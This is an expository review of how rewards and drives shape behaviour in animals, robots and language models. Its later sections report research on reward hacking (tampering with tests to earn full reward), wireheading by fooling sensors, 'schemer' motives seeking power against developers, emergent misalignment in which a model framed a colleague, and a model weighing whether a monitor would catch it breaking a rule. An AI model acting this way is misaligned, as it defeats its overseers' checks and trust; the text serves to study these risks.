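A reward function is *misspecified* when an agent can earn a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 each time it puts a parcel on the delivery shelf. It could keep earning rewards by taking the same parcel off and putting it back all day. Chen and Macosko cite a boat-racing game in which an agent went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race.

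A reward can also leave out something the agent needs to do. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that could decide when to mate. When the agents learned from a reward based on their energy, they chose to mate less often, so learning worked against evolution. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for mating.

Some errors in a reward function appear only when an agent becomes more capable. Byrnes thinks a reward for increasing a bank balance would work at first, but a sufficiently capable agent might borrow money or hack the bank's website. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) warns that a badly written reward may cause serious problems in agents that learn for days or months. A change in the environment can also expose errors. Caribou migrate according to day length, but the plants they eat grow according to temperature, so climate change has created a mismatch between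 the timing of migration and plant growth.

### Seizing the reward signal

In *wireheading*, an agent manipulates its reward signal instead of doing what the signal is supposed to measure. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, summarises earlier research on three ways to do this. An agent can change its reward function, the feedback from which it learns that function, or the information the function receives. The warehouse robot might rewrite its code to earn 1,000 per parcel, pressure the manager who rates its work, or hold a cold pack against its temperature sensor. If its motors are 5 units too hot, the squared drive is 25, so making the sensor read normal would earn the full 25 while the motors continued to overheat.

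An agent that learns only by trial and error has to discover such a trick by accident. A planning agent might predict it, but whether it chooses the trick depends on how it evaluates plans. A robot will favour the cold pack if it applies its drive function to the sensor readings it expects, but not if it applies the function to the motor temperatures it expects and its model distinguishes the motor from the sensor. Likewise, people may expect an addictive drug to be intensely rewarding but avoid it because they do not want to become addicted.

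### Searching for the best reward

Instead of writing the reward, a designer can specify how to judge the agent's whole life and have a program search for the reward that leads to the best lives. Singh and colleagues define the *optimal reward function* for an agent $A$ as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

$R_A$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, and $h$ is the history of an agent that learns from reward function $r$ in a randomly drawn environment. The *fitness function* $F$ scores that history, but the agent never receives $F$.

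In their experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one step, and its fitness was the number of steps it spent not hungry. Water did not count towards fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After it drank, it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, and this one did best:

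| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward function penalises thirst by an extra 0.04 per step while the agent is hungry, although the fitness function ignores thirst. Every reward function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The penalty gives the agent an immediate reason to drink, before it has learned that drinking lets it eat. Relief from thirst lasts about ten steps on average, so a drink spares a hungry agent a total penalty of about 0.4, less than the 0.5 reward it gets for a step without hunger. With some reward functions that put more weight on water, the agent avoided thirst but ate less.

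An agent that could work out all the consequences in advance would not need the penalty. The best reward therefore depends on the agent's limitations as well as the designer's goal. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) treats the problem as designing rewards for "bounded agents". A robot that learns slowly, for example, could make more deliveries if it also received a small reward for charging than if it were rewarded for deliveries alone.

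The experiment also illustrates how to divide the work between evolution and learning. Water was useful in every environment, so the search could build its value into the reward, but its location varied, so each agent had to learn where it was.

### Rewards that evolve

Exhaustive search works only when there are few candidates. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) let simulated creatures inherit two neural networks. One chose actions and could learn, while the other evaluated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. These evaluations trained the first network, and evolution gradually improved the second. Populations with both evolution and learning survived better than those with only one. Singh and colleagues point out that the evaluating network is more like a learned value function than a basic reward, since it evaluates situations that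 may lead to something good. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that such a system must evolve alongside the behaviour it evaluates.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, did without a central program that picks the fittest agents. Their agents died of hunger or old age, and those with more energy were more likely to have offspring. Each child inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes and learned from it throughout life:

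$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\,n_t + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a_t|$$

Here $n_t$ is the amount of food the agent has just eaten, $|a_t|$ is how hard it is moving, and the two $w$ terms are the inherited weights. Kanagawa and Doya expected a positive weight for food and a negative one for movement, because movement uses energy. The food weight did become positive, but the movement weight became slightly negative in some runs and strongly positive in others, even though rewarding movement can lead agents to waste energy. Rewards for movement were smaller when food was scarcer or changed location. When food was too plentiful, evolution stopped. Rewards for poor or poisonous food were also unstable, so evolution may not reliably produce a drive for something that has little effect on survival.

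Other programs search through a wider range of reward functions. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes reward signals evolved for agents playing the video game Pong. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that researchers have evolved rewards for simulated robots and Atari games as short formulas, so that people can read them.

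*Meta-learning* can replace random mutation. A program calculates how a small change to each number in the reward function would alter what the agent learns, and therefore its fitness, then adjusts the numbers to increase fitness. In 2020, Zeyu Zheng and colleagues used this method with agents that had to find an invisible goal, which stayed in place during each agent's life but moved between lives. The learned reward encouraged agents to explore until they found the goal and then keep returning to it. It also worked for agents with rearranged controls, because it specified what to achieve rather than which commands to use.

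Evolution may make some rewards less important. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that reward first leads a species to useful behaviour, and mutations then let information other than reward influence learning. If that information helps, selection preserves the change, and later generations need less reward to learn the same behaviour.

### Selection without reward

Shkolnikov removed the reward altogether in an experiment published in September 2026. The aim was to develop an "artificial id", a component that determines whether an agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing, while a separate reasoning system works out how. Simulated bodies moved around a dish containing food. In the main version, each body had a controller with only 20 adjustable numbers, which turned sensor readings into movement. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly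 near food. When it expired, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller replaced it.

No controller received a reward or could observe how much time it had left. Selection still favoured controllers that stayed near food, because they lived longer and had more chances to be copied. Shkolnikov ran each condition three times, and each run had 2,048 lineages and lasted 100 controller lifetimes.

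A separate, hand-written command pushed each body towards a rough estimate of the food's location. In the first world, this estimate was fairly accurate. Selection produced a nearly constant backward push that stopped the body from turning and left it just inside the feeding zone. A controller without sensors could do the same. A hand-built controller that steered by its sensors did better, so the evolved solution was simple but not the best available.

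In the second world, the estimate was out of date and the trick no longer worked well. The share of time bodies spent near food rose from 0.034 to 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 in the three runs. The best constant push reached 0.405, and a hand-built controller reached 0.674. Removing the food-direction sensor sharply reduced performance, so the evolved controllers were using it.

Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in that sensor's signal. Populations that could no longer mutate spent less than 1 per cent of their time near food, while those that could still mutate recovered in all three runs.

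The population adapted, but individual controllers did not. None had an internal measure of need or a reward to relearn from, so a controller with the wrong response kept it for life. By contrast, one of Kanagawa and Doya's agents could in principle relearn how to reach food, because its inherited reward would still favour eating. Shkolnikov's experiment therefore shows that selection can produce useful pursuit without reward, but the result is closer to an evolved reflex than to a drive.

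Shkolnikov proposes coupling a much larger artificial id to a language model, which would plan and carry out whatever the id favours. The experiment did not test this coupling.

### What each method costs

Writing a reward by hand requires the least computation, since the agent trains only once for each version, while search requires training an agent for every candidate. Running each of Singh and colleagues' 3,240 reward functions for a single lifetime takes 243 million steps, or nearly eight years for a robot taking one step per second. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the heavy computation to running one learning process inside another. Selection without reward avoids the inner learning process but still needs many lives, about 200,000 per run in Shkolnikov's experiment. Such searches are therefore practical mainly in simulation, and their results may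 not transfer to a real warehouse.

A written reward is easy to read, but the behaviour it produces may surprise its author. Search tests behaviour directly, but only in the environments the designer includes. It can also produce unexpected rewards, such as Kanagawa and Doya's strong reward for movement. An evolved controller has no separate reward function to inspect, so engineers must infer what it pursues from its behaviour.

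Designers have the most direct control when they write the reward themselves, because they can change one term and train the agent again. With search, they control the fitness function and the set of candidate rewards, so a mistake in the fitness function can produce a reward that works very well for the wrong goal. With selection alone, they control only the conditions for survival, and behaviour may keep changing after deployment if selection continues. Shkolnikov recommends keeping permissions and hard limits outside the adaptive part.

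A designer can also combine the methods. For the warehouse robot, the designer could write the terms for charge, heat and deliveries, use a search in simulation to set their weights, and fix those weights before the robot starts work.

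## How motivations develop over a lifetime

A robot whose reward weights never change can still learn to want new things. It may start seeking out a corridor, a green light or a particular manager because each has led to recharging. Animals learn to want things this way too, but age and hormones also change the strength of their drives and what they learn from a given experience.

### One new desire

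Byrnes uses his own fondness for prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, to illustrate how a want forms. Before his first bite, his cortex had built a model of the world, including cakes and bakeries, by predicting what his senses would register next. This learning needs no reward, because the next sight or sound shows whether a prediction was right.

When Byrnes bites into the cake, taste signals go to both the cortex and the brainstem. Inborn circuits in the brainstem combine the taste with the current state of the body and trigger salivation, hormones and a basic reward. His learned predictors had predicted only a mild reaction, so the brainstem sends a correction. These predictors learn from the body's reactions rather than from his opinions, so they could be wrong even though he might have said beforehand that the cake would be delicious. From then on, when he thinks of eating this cake,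 they predict something very good.

That prediction also has to lead to plans. A thought about the cake may be an idle memory, a vague plan, a decision to phone the bakery or the sight of a loaded fork. Byrnes proposes that people learn early in life that idle thoughts often lead to plans, and plans to the real thing. One good bite therefore gives value to the whole sequence, most of all to the thoughts closest to eating. Each step from daydream to purchase raises the predicted value, so the brain keeps the new thought and drops the old one. The robot in the corridor had no such general pattern to draw on, so it needed two trips before any value reached the green light.

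A reader objected that a vivid fantasy about cake brings it to mind more strongly than looking for a cash machine to pay for it, although finding the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes revised his account in January 2026 and no longer specifies what marks a thought as realistic. He argues that the brain must have some signal for this, since people can tell plans from daydreams, but admits that he has no rigorous model of this step.

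### Wants that outlive their origin

Food is rewarding in itself, but animals also learn to work for things that are not. In 1936, John Wolfe reported that chimpanzees would work for poker chips that they could exchange for grapes. The chips had become *conditioned reinforcers*, which strengthen behaviour only because of what they have led to. Tastes can change in a similar way. In 1988, Anthony Sclafani and Jeffrey Nissenbaum gave rats two flavours of water. When a rat drank one, a tube delivered a starch solution to its stomach, and when it drank the other, the tube delivered water. The rats came to strongly prefer the flavour that accompanied the starch.

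A want can also persist after its original reason has gone. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport named this *functional autonomy*. One of his examples was a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a rich banker.

In 1982, Christopher Adams showed that practice can turn a purposeful action into a habit in rats. He trained rats to press a lever for sugar, rewarding either 100 or 500 presses. He then made the sugar repellent by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea, and gave the rats the lever without any sugar. Rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less, but those with 500 kept pressing. The effect may not carry over easily to people, since Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce it in human volunteers had failed.

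### Learning whom to follow

Some desires form readily only at a certain age. In *filial imprinting*, a newly hatched chick or duckling learns the appearance of a moving object, normally its mother, and follows it. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes experiments in which chicks spent 15 minutes with a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder. Two days later, they still preferred the one they had seen.

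Chicks exposed to an object for an hour preferred it about as strongly as chicks exposed for 15 minutes. When the experimenters showed them the other object the next day, the original preference weakened in both groups, but less in the chicks exposed for an hour. To learn how firmly an agent holds a preference, researchers should therefore try to change it as well as measure it.

McCabe locates the imprinting memory in a small region of the chick's forebrain. Chicks that lose this region before training do not imprint. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the region electrically for a total of five hours at one of two frequencies. The chicks later approached a light that flashed at the frequency they had received, so the researchers had created a preference without showing the chicks anything.

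*Visual Imprinting in Birds* explains that a chick can start to imprint only once it can perceive the object, is motivated to approach it and can move. The period for imprinting usually closes within a day or two of hatching, but *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* notes that it lasts a few days longer if no suitable object appears. Imprinting causes thyroid hormone to flow into the brain. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that chicks four to six days old, which normally can no longer imprint, can do so about half an hour after an injection of this hormone. The hormone cannot extend the period beyond about ten days.

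### When pain attracts

In rats, the same experience can produce opposite preferences at different ages. If pups in their first nine days smell a new odour while receiving a mild shock, they later approach the odour. Slightly older pups avoid it, unless their mother was present during training. According to *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress*, even an anaesthetised mother has this effect, so it does not depend on her behaviour.

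Moriceau and Sullivan (2006), in *Maternal presence serves as a switch between learning fear and attraction*, traced the effect to the stress hormone corticosterone. The mother's presence keeps the hormone low, which keeps the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning fear, inactive. When they infused corticosterone into the amygdala, pups learned to avoid the odour even with their mother there. A reward function that always scored a shock as −5 could not reproduce these results, because what a pup learns from the shock depends on its age, its hormones and whether its mother is present.

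Nursery World's *What research tells us (the science bit)* describes a similar experiment with children. They learned that one shape came with an unpleasant sound and another with silence, then chose between two doors marked with the shapes, with prizes behind both. Children who had learned alone consistently chose the silent shape, while those who had learned with a parent present modestly preferred the shape paired with the sound. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why children become attached even to abusive parents.

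Motivations can still change strongly in adulthood. In *Neural circuit plasticity transforms infant neglect into maternal care*, adult female mice with no experience of pups at first avoided them. After one session of two to three hours with a mother and her litter, they began spending time near pups. The comparison group had spent the same time with another adult but no pups.

### Reward in adolescence

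Many psychologists think that sensitivity to reward peaks in the teenage years. BOLD's *The thrill of winning and the teenage brain* describes a Dutch study that scanned 299 people aged 8 to 25 while they guessed coin tosses for money. The response of the nucleus accumbens to winning rose from age 8, peaked at around 16 and then declined. The researchers scanned most participants again two years later, so the study provides stronger evidence than a single comparison of older and younger people. Changes in the response also correlated with changes in testosterone.

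Other results conflict with the expected pattern, in which the brain's response to reward peaks in mid-adolescence. *A brief child-friendly reward task reliably activates the ventral striatum* reports on two samples of young people aged 7 to 19. In the older sample, the ventral striatum's response to reward fell until mid-adolescence and then rose. Among only those aged 10 to 18, it rose throughout. Puberty made no difference to the response in either sample.

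Part of the disagreement may concern what "reward sensitivity" means. *The connecting brain in context*, a review, cites studies in which adolescents gave too much weight to bad outcomes, others in which they were simply quicker to act, and work in which adolescent rats adapted better when the rewarded choice changed. An engineer who raised a young robot's reward weights to imitate teenagers would rely on an unsettled finding. Even if the peak is real, a stronger brain response to winning money could reflect a larger reward, a larger prediction error or more attention to the game.

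### Robots that acquire values

In the 1990s, Gerald Edelman, Olaf Sporns and their colleagues began modelling how a few inborn values could give rise to many learned ones. *Value-dependent selection in the brain* (Friston, Tononi and colleagues, 1994) describes a *value system* as a set of neurons that responds to cues that were important in evolution. These neurons broadcast their response widely, which changes the connections behind recent behaviour. If the connections into the value system can also change, a new cue can come to activate it.

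*Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes Darwin VII, a robot that learned to tell by sight which metal blocks would "taste" good. It had a camera, microphones and a gripper that tasted blocks by measuring how well they conducted electricity. Its simulated brain had about 20,000 units and 450,000 connections. Striped blocks conducted well and tasted good, while blocks with blobs tasted bad. At first the robot accepted or rejected blocks only by taste. After about ten encounters, it could respond to the pattern alone, and it did so correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Before gripping anything, it backed away from blobs, and its positive value units became active when it saw stripes.

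Darwin VII learned new triggers for value, but its inborn rule that conduction is good stayed the same, which makes its preferences easy to trace. Critics of value systems object that such a rule works only while its sensor works, and only in situations the designer foresaw. If the good blocks rusted and stopped conducting, Darwin VII would learn to avoid them, even if they were still useful.

Edelman's group also switched which blocks tasted good, to study how the robot reversed what it had learned. For a robot to reverse an aversion, something must lead it to try the avoided blocks again. According to the Krasnow Institute, work on this type of robot suggested that it is important to have different learning rates for reward and punishment. Fast learning from punishment protects an animal from eating the same poison twice, but it also makes mistaken aversions easy to acquire.

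### Robots with a caregiver

Infants explore more confidently when someone they trust is nearby. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014), in *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, built a similar dependence into a Nao, a small humanoid robot that stepped sideways along a table of toys. Two neural networks learned what it saw. Their errors and adjustments produced a level of stimulation, $S_t$, which fed into the robot's arousal, $A_t$:

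$$A_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\tau A_{t-1} + S_t}{\tau + 1} & \text{if comfort } C_t \le 0.1 \\[2ex] A_{t-1} - \alpha\, C_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the robot receives no comfort, its arousal is a running average of stimulation, and $\tau$ sets how slowly it changes. A touch on the head or the sight of a face provides comfort, which lowers arousal at a rate set by $\alpha$. When arousal was above 0.6, the robot looked for a human. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it stayed and studied the toys in front of it. Below 0.4, it moved on.

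Hiolle and colleagues compared a "needy" robot, whose comfort faded quickly, with an "independent" one, whose comfort lasted longer. Once contact ends, comfort shrinks to 70 per cent of its previous level at each step in the needy robot and to 95 per cent in the independent one. Each step takes 0.3 seconds, so comfort that starts at 1 falls to 0.1 after about 2 seconds in the needy robot and 13 seconds in the independent one.

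An automatic caregiver answered every request, and each robot made ten runs at a sparse table and ten at a crowded one. At the sparse table, both moved at a similar pace, although the needy robot asked for much more comfort. At the crowded table, the independent robot took 140 seconds to pass the toys twice, and the needy one 170. Hiolle and colleagues conclude that the independent robot explored more and the needy one learned more. The robots' movements directly support the first conclusion, but the second is inferred from time spent and falling arousal, without a separate test of what each robot remembered.

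In a third experiment, the robot adjusted its own neediness. It kept an estimate $R$ of how reliably its caregiver responded, between 0 and 1, and used it to set the share of comfort that survived each step:

$$\beta = 0.7 + 0.3\,(1 - R)$$

The robot became needier and studied objects for longer when the experimenter answered its calls, and became more independent when the experimenter ignored it. The formula works poorly at the extreme of $R = 0.05$, where comfort would take about 46 seconds to fade. A long-neglected robot that someone finally patted would therefore walk past new objects without studying them.

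The caregiver can steer what the robot learns by comforting it. A little comfort keeps the robot at a difficult object, while more makes it move on to the next one. But people may not choose the amount that is best for learning. In an earlier study by the same group, volunteers preferred the needy robot because it seemed more responsive. The robot's attachment is shallower than a chick's, since any face or touch comforts it equally.

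### Growing up in stages

These robots belong to developmental robotics, a field that also tries to copy the order in which infants acquire skills. Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental robotics*, point out that reaching depends on control of the head and a steady trunk, so an infant has to master those first. They also review the idea that early limitations are useful. Blurred vision may reduce the amount of information a newborn has to process, and restricting which joints a learner can move may help it develop coordinated movements.

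Merrick's Lego robots fit this idea, since the one with a single motor learned to walk while the one with two did not. But dividing development into stages too neatly can mislead a designer. Lungarella and colleagues note that in real development, different systems change at different speeds and skills sometimes get worse before they improve.

### Which drives to switch on, and when

The warehouse robot needs working drives to recharge and stay cool from the first day. A designer can add curiosity once the robot docks reliably, and a drive for human approval once it can recognise people. If the approval drive starts too early, the robot may attach it to whatever triggers its person detector, as a newly hatched chick can imprint on a red box. But the robot may already have formed habits of ignoring people if the designer waits too long.

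Following the example of chicks, a designer can end such a period once the robot has learned what it was meant to learn, with a fixed time limit in case it never does. A drive may also have nothing left to act on. Hiolle and Cañamero's earlier robots learned every object in their arena and ended up turning quickly on the spot, which the researchers called a "bored state". A robot that reaches this point needs new surroundings or another drive to take over.

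### Whether set points may move

A set point that suits a new robot can be wrong for an old one. Suppose a worn battery holds only 8 of its original 10 units of charge. If the set point stays at 10, a fully charged robot has a deficit of 2. The drive is the square of the deficit, so using one unit raises it by $3^2 - 2^2 = 5$, compared with 1 when the battery was new. The robot becomes less likely to leave the charger, although its work has not changed.

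The set point should therefore follow the battery's real capacity, as engineers measure it during maintenance, so that the robot still cannot change it.

### Whether learning ever stops

Continued learning normally keeps a robot's wants connected to its drives, because each visit to a broken charger lowers the value of the route there. The connection fails when the robot avoids the place where it would discover its mistake, or when repetition alone strengthens a behaviour. Suppose the robot stores its route to the charger as a habit of strength 0.6 and learns from action prediction errors at a rate of 0.5. The next two trips raise the habit's strength to 0.8 and then 0.9, whether or not the charger works. An engineer can use Adams's test to check for such a habit, by filling the battery and seeing whether the robot still sets off for the charger.

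Learning can also erase values that the robot still needs. A neural network stores many values in the same connections, so training in a second warehouse can overwrite what the robot learned in the first. Engineers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Values that apply only in rare situations are especially vulnerable. A robot that learned not to block a fire exit may lose that aversion after a year in a building where it never passes one. To reduce forgetting, engineers can mix old experiences into new training or make the connections that mattered most in the past harder to change. The second method has an effect like the chick's extra 45 minutes of exposure, but if it is applied too strongly, the robot cannot adapt when the charger moves.

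Stopping all learning avoids both problems but leaves every error in place, much as Shkolnikov's populations could not recover once they stopped mutating.

### Learning after deployment

An animal's drives and learning operate together throughout its life, whereas a deployed language model's weights usually stay fixed. A conversation that goes badly therefore has no lasting effect on the model unless the developer retrains it.

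Long-term memory changes this only in part. The Claude agents on Cloos and colleagues' island carried lessons forward in their notes, and the mistaken lesson about placing blocks worked like a learned aversion that had persisted after the reason for it was gone. Unlike a rat's habit, it was written in plain language, so the researchers could delete it. But the notes had no drive behind them, and how strongly a note affected an agent depended on dispositions the model already had from training.

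Some smaller systems, such as the simulated search agents of Shan and colleagues, learn while their drives operate. However, their designers fixed the rule that turns battery level into reward, so the agents' values can change but the drive cannot mature as an animal's does.

If developers let a deployed language model's weights keep changing, they would have to choose a training signal to play the role that drives play in animals. Users' approval would be the easiest signal to collect. A model trained on it could acquire new wants from a single user, much as a chick that imprints on a box comes to want to stay near it.

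## How training shapes the motivations of language models

A language model has no battery to keep charged, and when it works for hours on a programming job, much of its persistence comes from a *harness*, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. Shkolnikov describes how a schedule starts the run, an objective specifies the result to pursue, a verifier checks that result, and other rules determine whether the model tries again or stops. Some harnesses rewrite their own prompts and code, but an external score still determines which changes they keep.

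An engineer who sees an agent try to fix the same bug for the tenth time should therefore remove the retry rule before concluding that the model itself is persistent. But the harness can't fully explain why, on Cloos and colleagues' island, some models did far more than others in much the same set-up. Such differences can come from the human motives a model has learned from text, from its assistant character, and from behaviour that reinforcement learning has strengthened.

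### Motives from text and from a character

To predict text, a language model has to predict how people write and act. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. A model trained on such text learns how motives lead to actions, including motives such as hunger that depend on a body the model does not have.

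In post-training, developers cannot specify what the assistant character should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. Sofroniew and colleagues found that internal patterns representing emotions affect how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves as the assistant, including how often it cheats on tasks.

A language model can reproduce the behaviour of a desperate programmer without any internal shortage like a hungry rat's lack of food, so there may be no way to measure when the motive has been satisfied.

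### Preferences and checkable tasks

Developers often begin with comparisons. People, or another language model, see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If answer $A$ scores 2 and answer $B$ scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose $A$ about 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward model is therefore a learned reward function, and the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created such a case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by teaching a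 model about errors in reward models and then training it to exploit them.

*Direct preference optimisation*, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, relative to a saved copy of the original model. In effect, the score of an answer becomes

$$r(A) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}$$

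where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives the answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability the saved copy gives it, and $\beta$ controls how far the model moves. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training has doubled the probability of $A$ and halved that of $B$. The scores then differ by $\log 4$, or about 1.39, which corresponds to an 80 per cent chance that people prefer $A$.

For mathematics and programming, a program can check the model's answers. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) gave a weight of 4 to passing the tests and 1 to using the right format. If each check is either passed or failed, a correct program in the right format earns 5, and so does one that passes by tampering with the tests. Such tampering is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead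 of doing the task.

Their learning algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the ones that score above average more likely. If three honest attempts fail and earn 1 each, and a fourth cheats and earns 5, the average is 2, so the algorithm makes cheating more likely. If all four fail honestly, they earn the same reward and don't change the model, so training can reinforce cheating only after the model has tried it.

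### Does the model come to want reward?

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on reward usually won't come to pursue reward. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens the computations it uses to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out that the button produces reward, but training has not strengthened any tendency to seek button presses. A robot that cares about tidying might even avoid pressing the button itself, because it could foresee that doing so would train it to stop tidying.

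Turner argues that training can select the agents that collect the most reward without making reward their aim, just as evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making that their aim. Selection for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and that goal is the only red object, training favours robots that seek red objects as strongly as robots that seek reward.

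Some proofs guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive, since an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world. In the essay, Turner also allows that agents may develop a weaker, secondary interest in reward, and that training on many different tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward. Turner had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

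A robot that starts with random settings has no concept of reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model has already read about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning. If the model considers what the grader will check and this helps it succeed, training strengthens that reasoning along with the solution.

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen's *behavioural selection model* includes both possibilities. It treats an AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions in certain contexts, and asks which patterns lead to actions that make training strengthen those same patterns. For a coding agent, a simplified causal graph runs from left to right:

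$$\text{actions} \rightarrow \text{tests passed, high ratings} \rightarrow \text{reward} \rightarrow \text{influence after deployment} \rightarrow \text{long-term results}$$

A motive can aim at any point in this graph. Its influence is how much it affects what the deployed AI does. To predict whether training will favour a motive, one can work out what an agent with that motive would do, then check whether those actions would increase the motive's influence.

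Suppose an agent wants the log file to show a high reward. If the best way to get this is to pass the tests, training will strengthen that motive. If the agent can edit the log without changing the reward the learning algorithm uses, doing so brings no advantage in training.

Three families of motives can fit training equally well:

| Family | What the agent pursues | Likely behaviour after deployment |
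|---|---|---|
| *Fitness-seekers* | Reward, or being selected, for its own sake | Probably continues to do whatever seems likely to be rewarded or selected |
| *Schemers* | A long-term result that requires influence after deployment | Seeks lasting power, possibly against its developers |
| *Kludges* | A mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing users | Depends on the mixture |

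Animals, with their separate drives such as hunger, fear and sexual attraction, resemble the third family.

All three families may behave identically in training. Developers could distinguish some of them by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward should accept, while a schemer that wants to be deployed should refuse, because accepting would reveal a motive that developers would try to remove. This test therefore detects reward-seekers but may miss a competent schemer.

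The motives that developers intend may fit training less well than any of these. If cheating earns more reward than following instructions, training favours motives that lead to cheating. But training does not search every possibility, and today's models still depend heavily on what they learned from text, so Mallen treats fit as one influence among several. A single general motive may be simpler than a large collection of narrow ones, and it can help with unfamiliar tasks. Narrow habits are quicker to apply, and they may be enough if training uses only a few kinds of reward. Mallen also argues that scheming is somewhat more likely because many different long-term goals would lead to it. One critic replied that counting goals in this way means little without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to learn.

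Another objection is that the model omits reflection. A capable AI might examine its own motives, notice conflicts among them and settle on values that training never directly selected. Mallen agreed, adding that reflection might even be the main cause of AI motivations and that the original account should have made this limit clearer. Mallen still considers the model useful in the short to medium term, and expects cultural processes to matter, as they have for people, once AIs can remember more and communicate better with one another. Tests before deployment could then miss motives that develop later.

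### What learning to cheat does to other behaviour

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can produce more than a narrow habit. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests in the company's own training environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four openly available models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. They built programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and instructed the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the loopholes.

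All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the loopholes. After training on the documents alone, only the Olmo models did. The effects on other behaviour were inconsistent. In the worst run with documents alone, the smaller Olmo model misbehaved an average of 12.8 per cent of the time across the tests. Much of that came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time. Only 2.5 per cent of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned.

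The same model also became somewhat more misaligned in a comparison run with the loopholes closed, so hacking may not explain the whole increase. The increase over the comparison run was clearer for the larger Olmo model. Training on the documents about cheating alone also increased misbehaviour in the larger Olmo and gpt-oss models, before any reinforcement learning could reward cheating.

Other experiments also found differences between models. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models trained on examples of hacks and then received tasks that did not ask for hacks. GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25 per cent of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5 per cent. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploits transferred to new tasks in limited ways. In several cases, the exploits lasted longer when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning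 than by imitating another model.

These results fit a mixture of context-dependent motives better than one general disposition to misbehave. They don't rule out reward-seeking, which might appear only when the model can guess how its work will be scored.

### Reasoning about graders

Some models write about scoring while they work. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines versions of the o3 model saved during reinforcement learning for capability, before safety training. On a set of alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this stage of training contained no such tests. More general reasoning about scoring and oversight also increased on difficult engineering tasks. The change appeared even in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about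 the same, so longer reasoning cannot fully explain it.

In one example, a model was told not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considered whether anyone would notice if it did, concluded that a monitor could see its code, and decided to comply. This would have looked like obedience to an observer who saw only the action.

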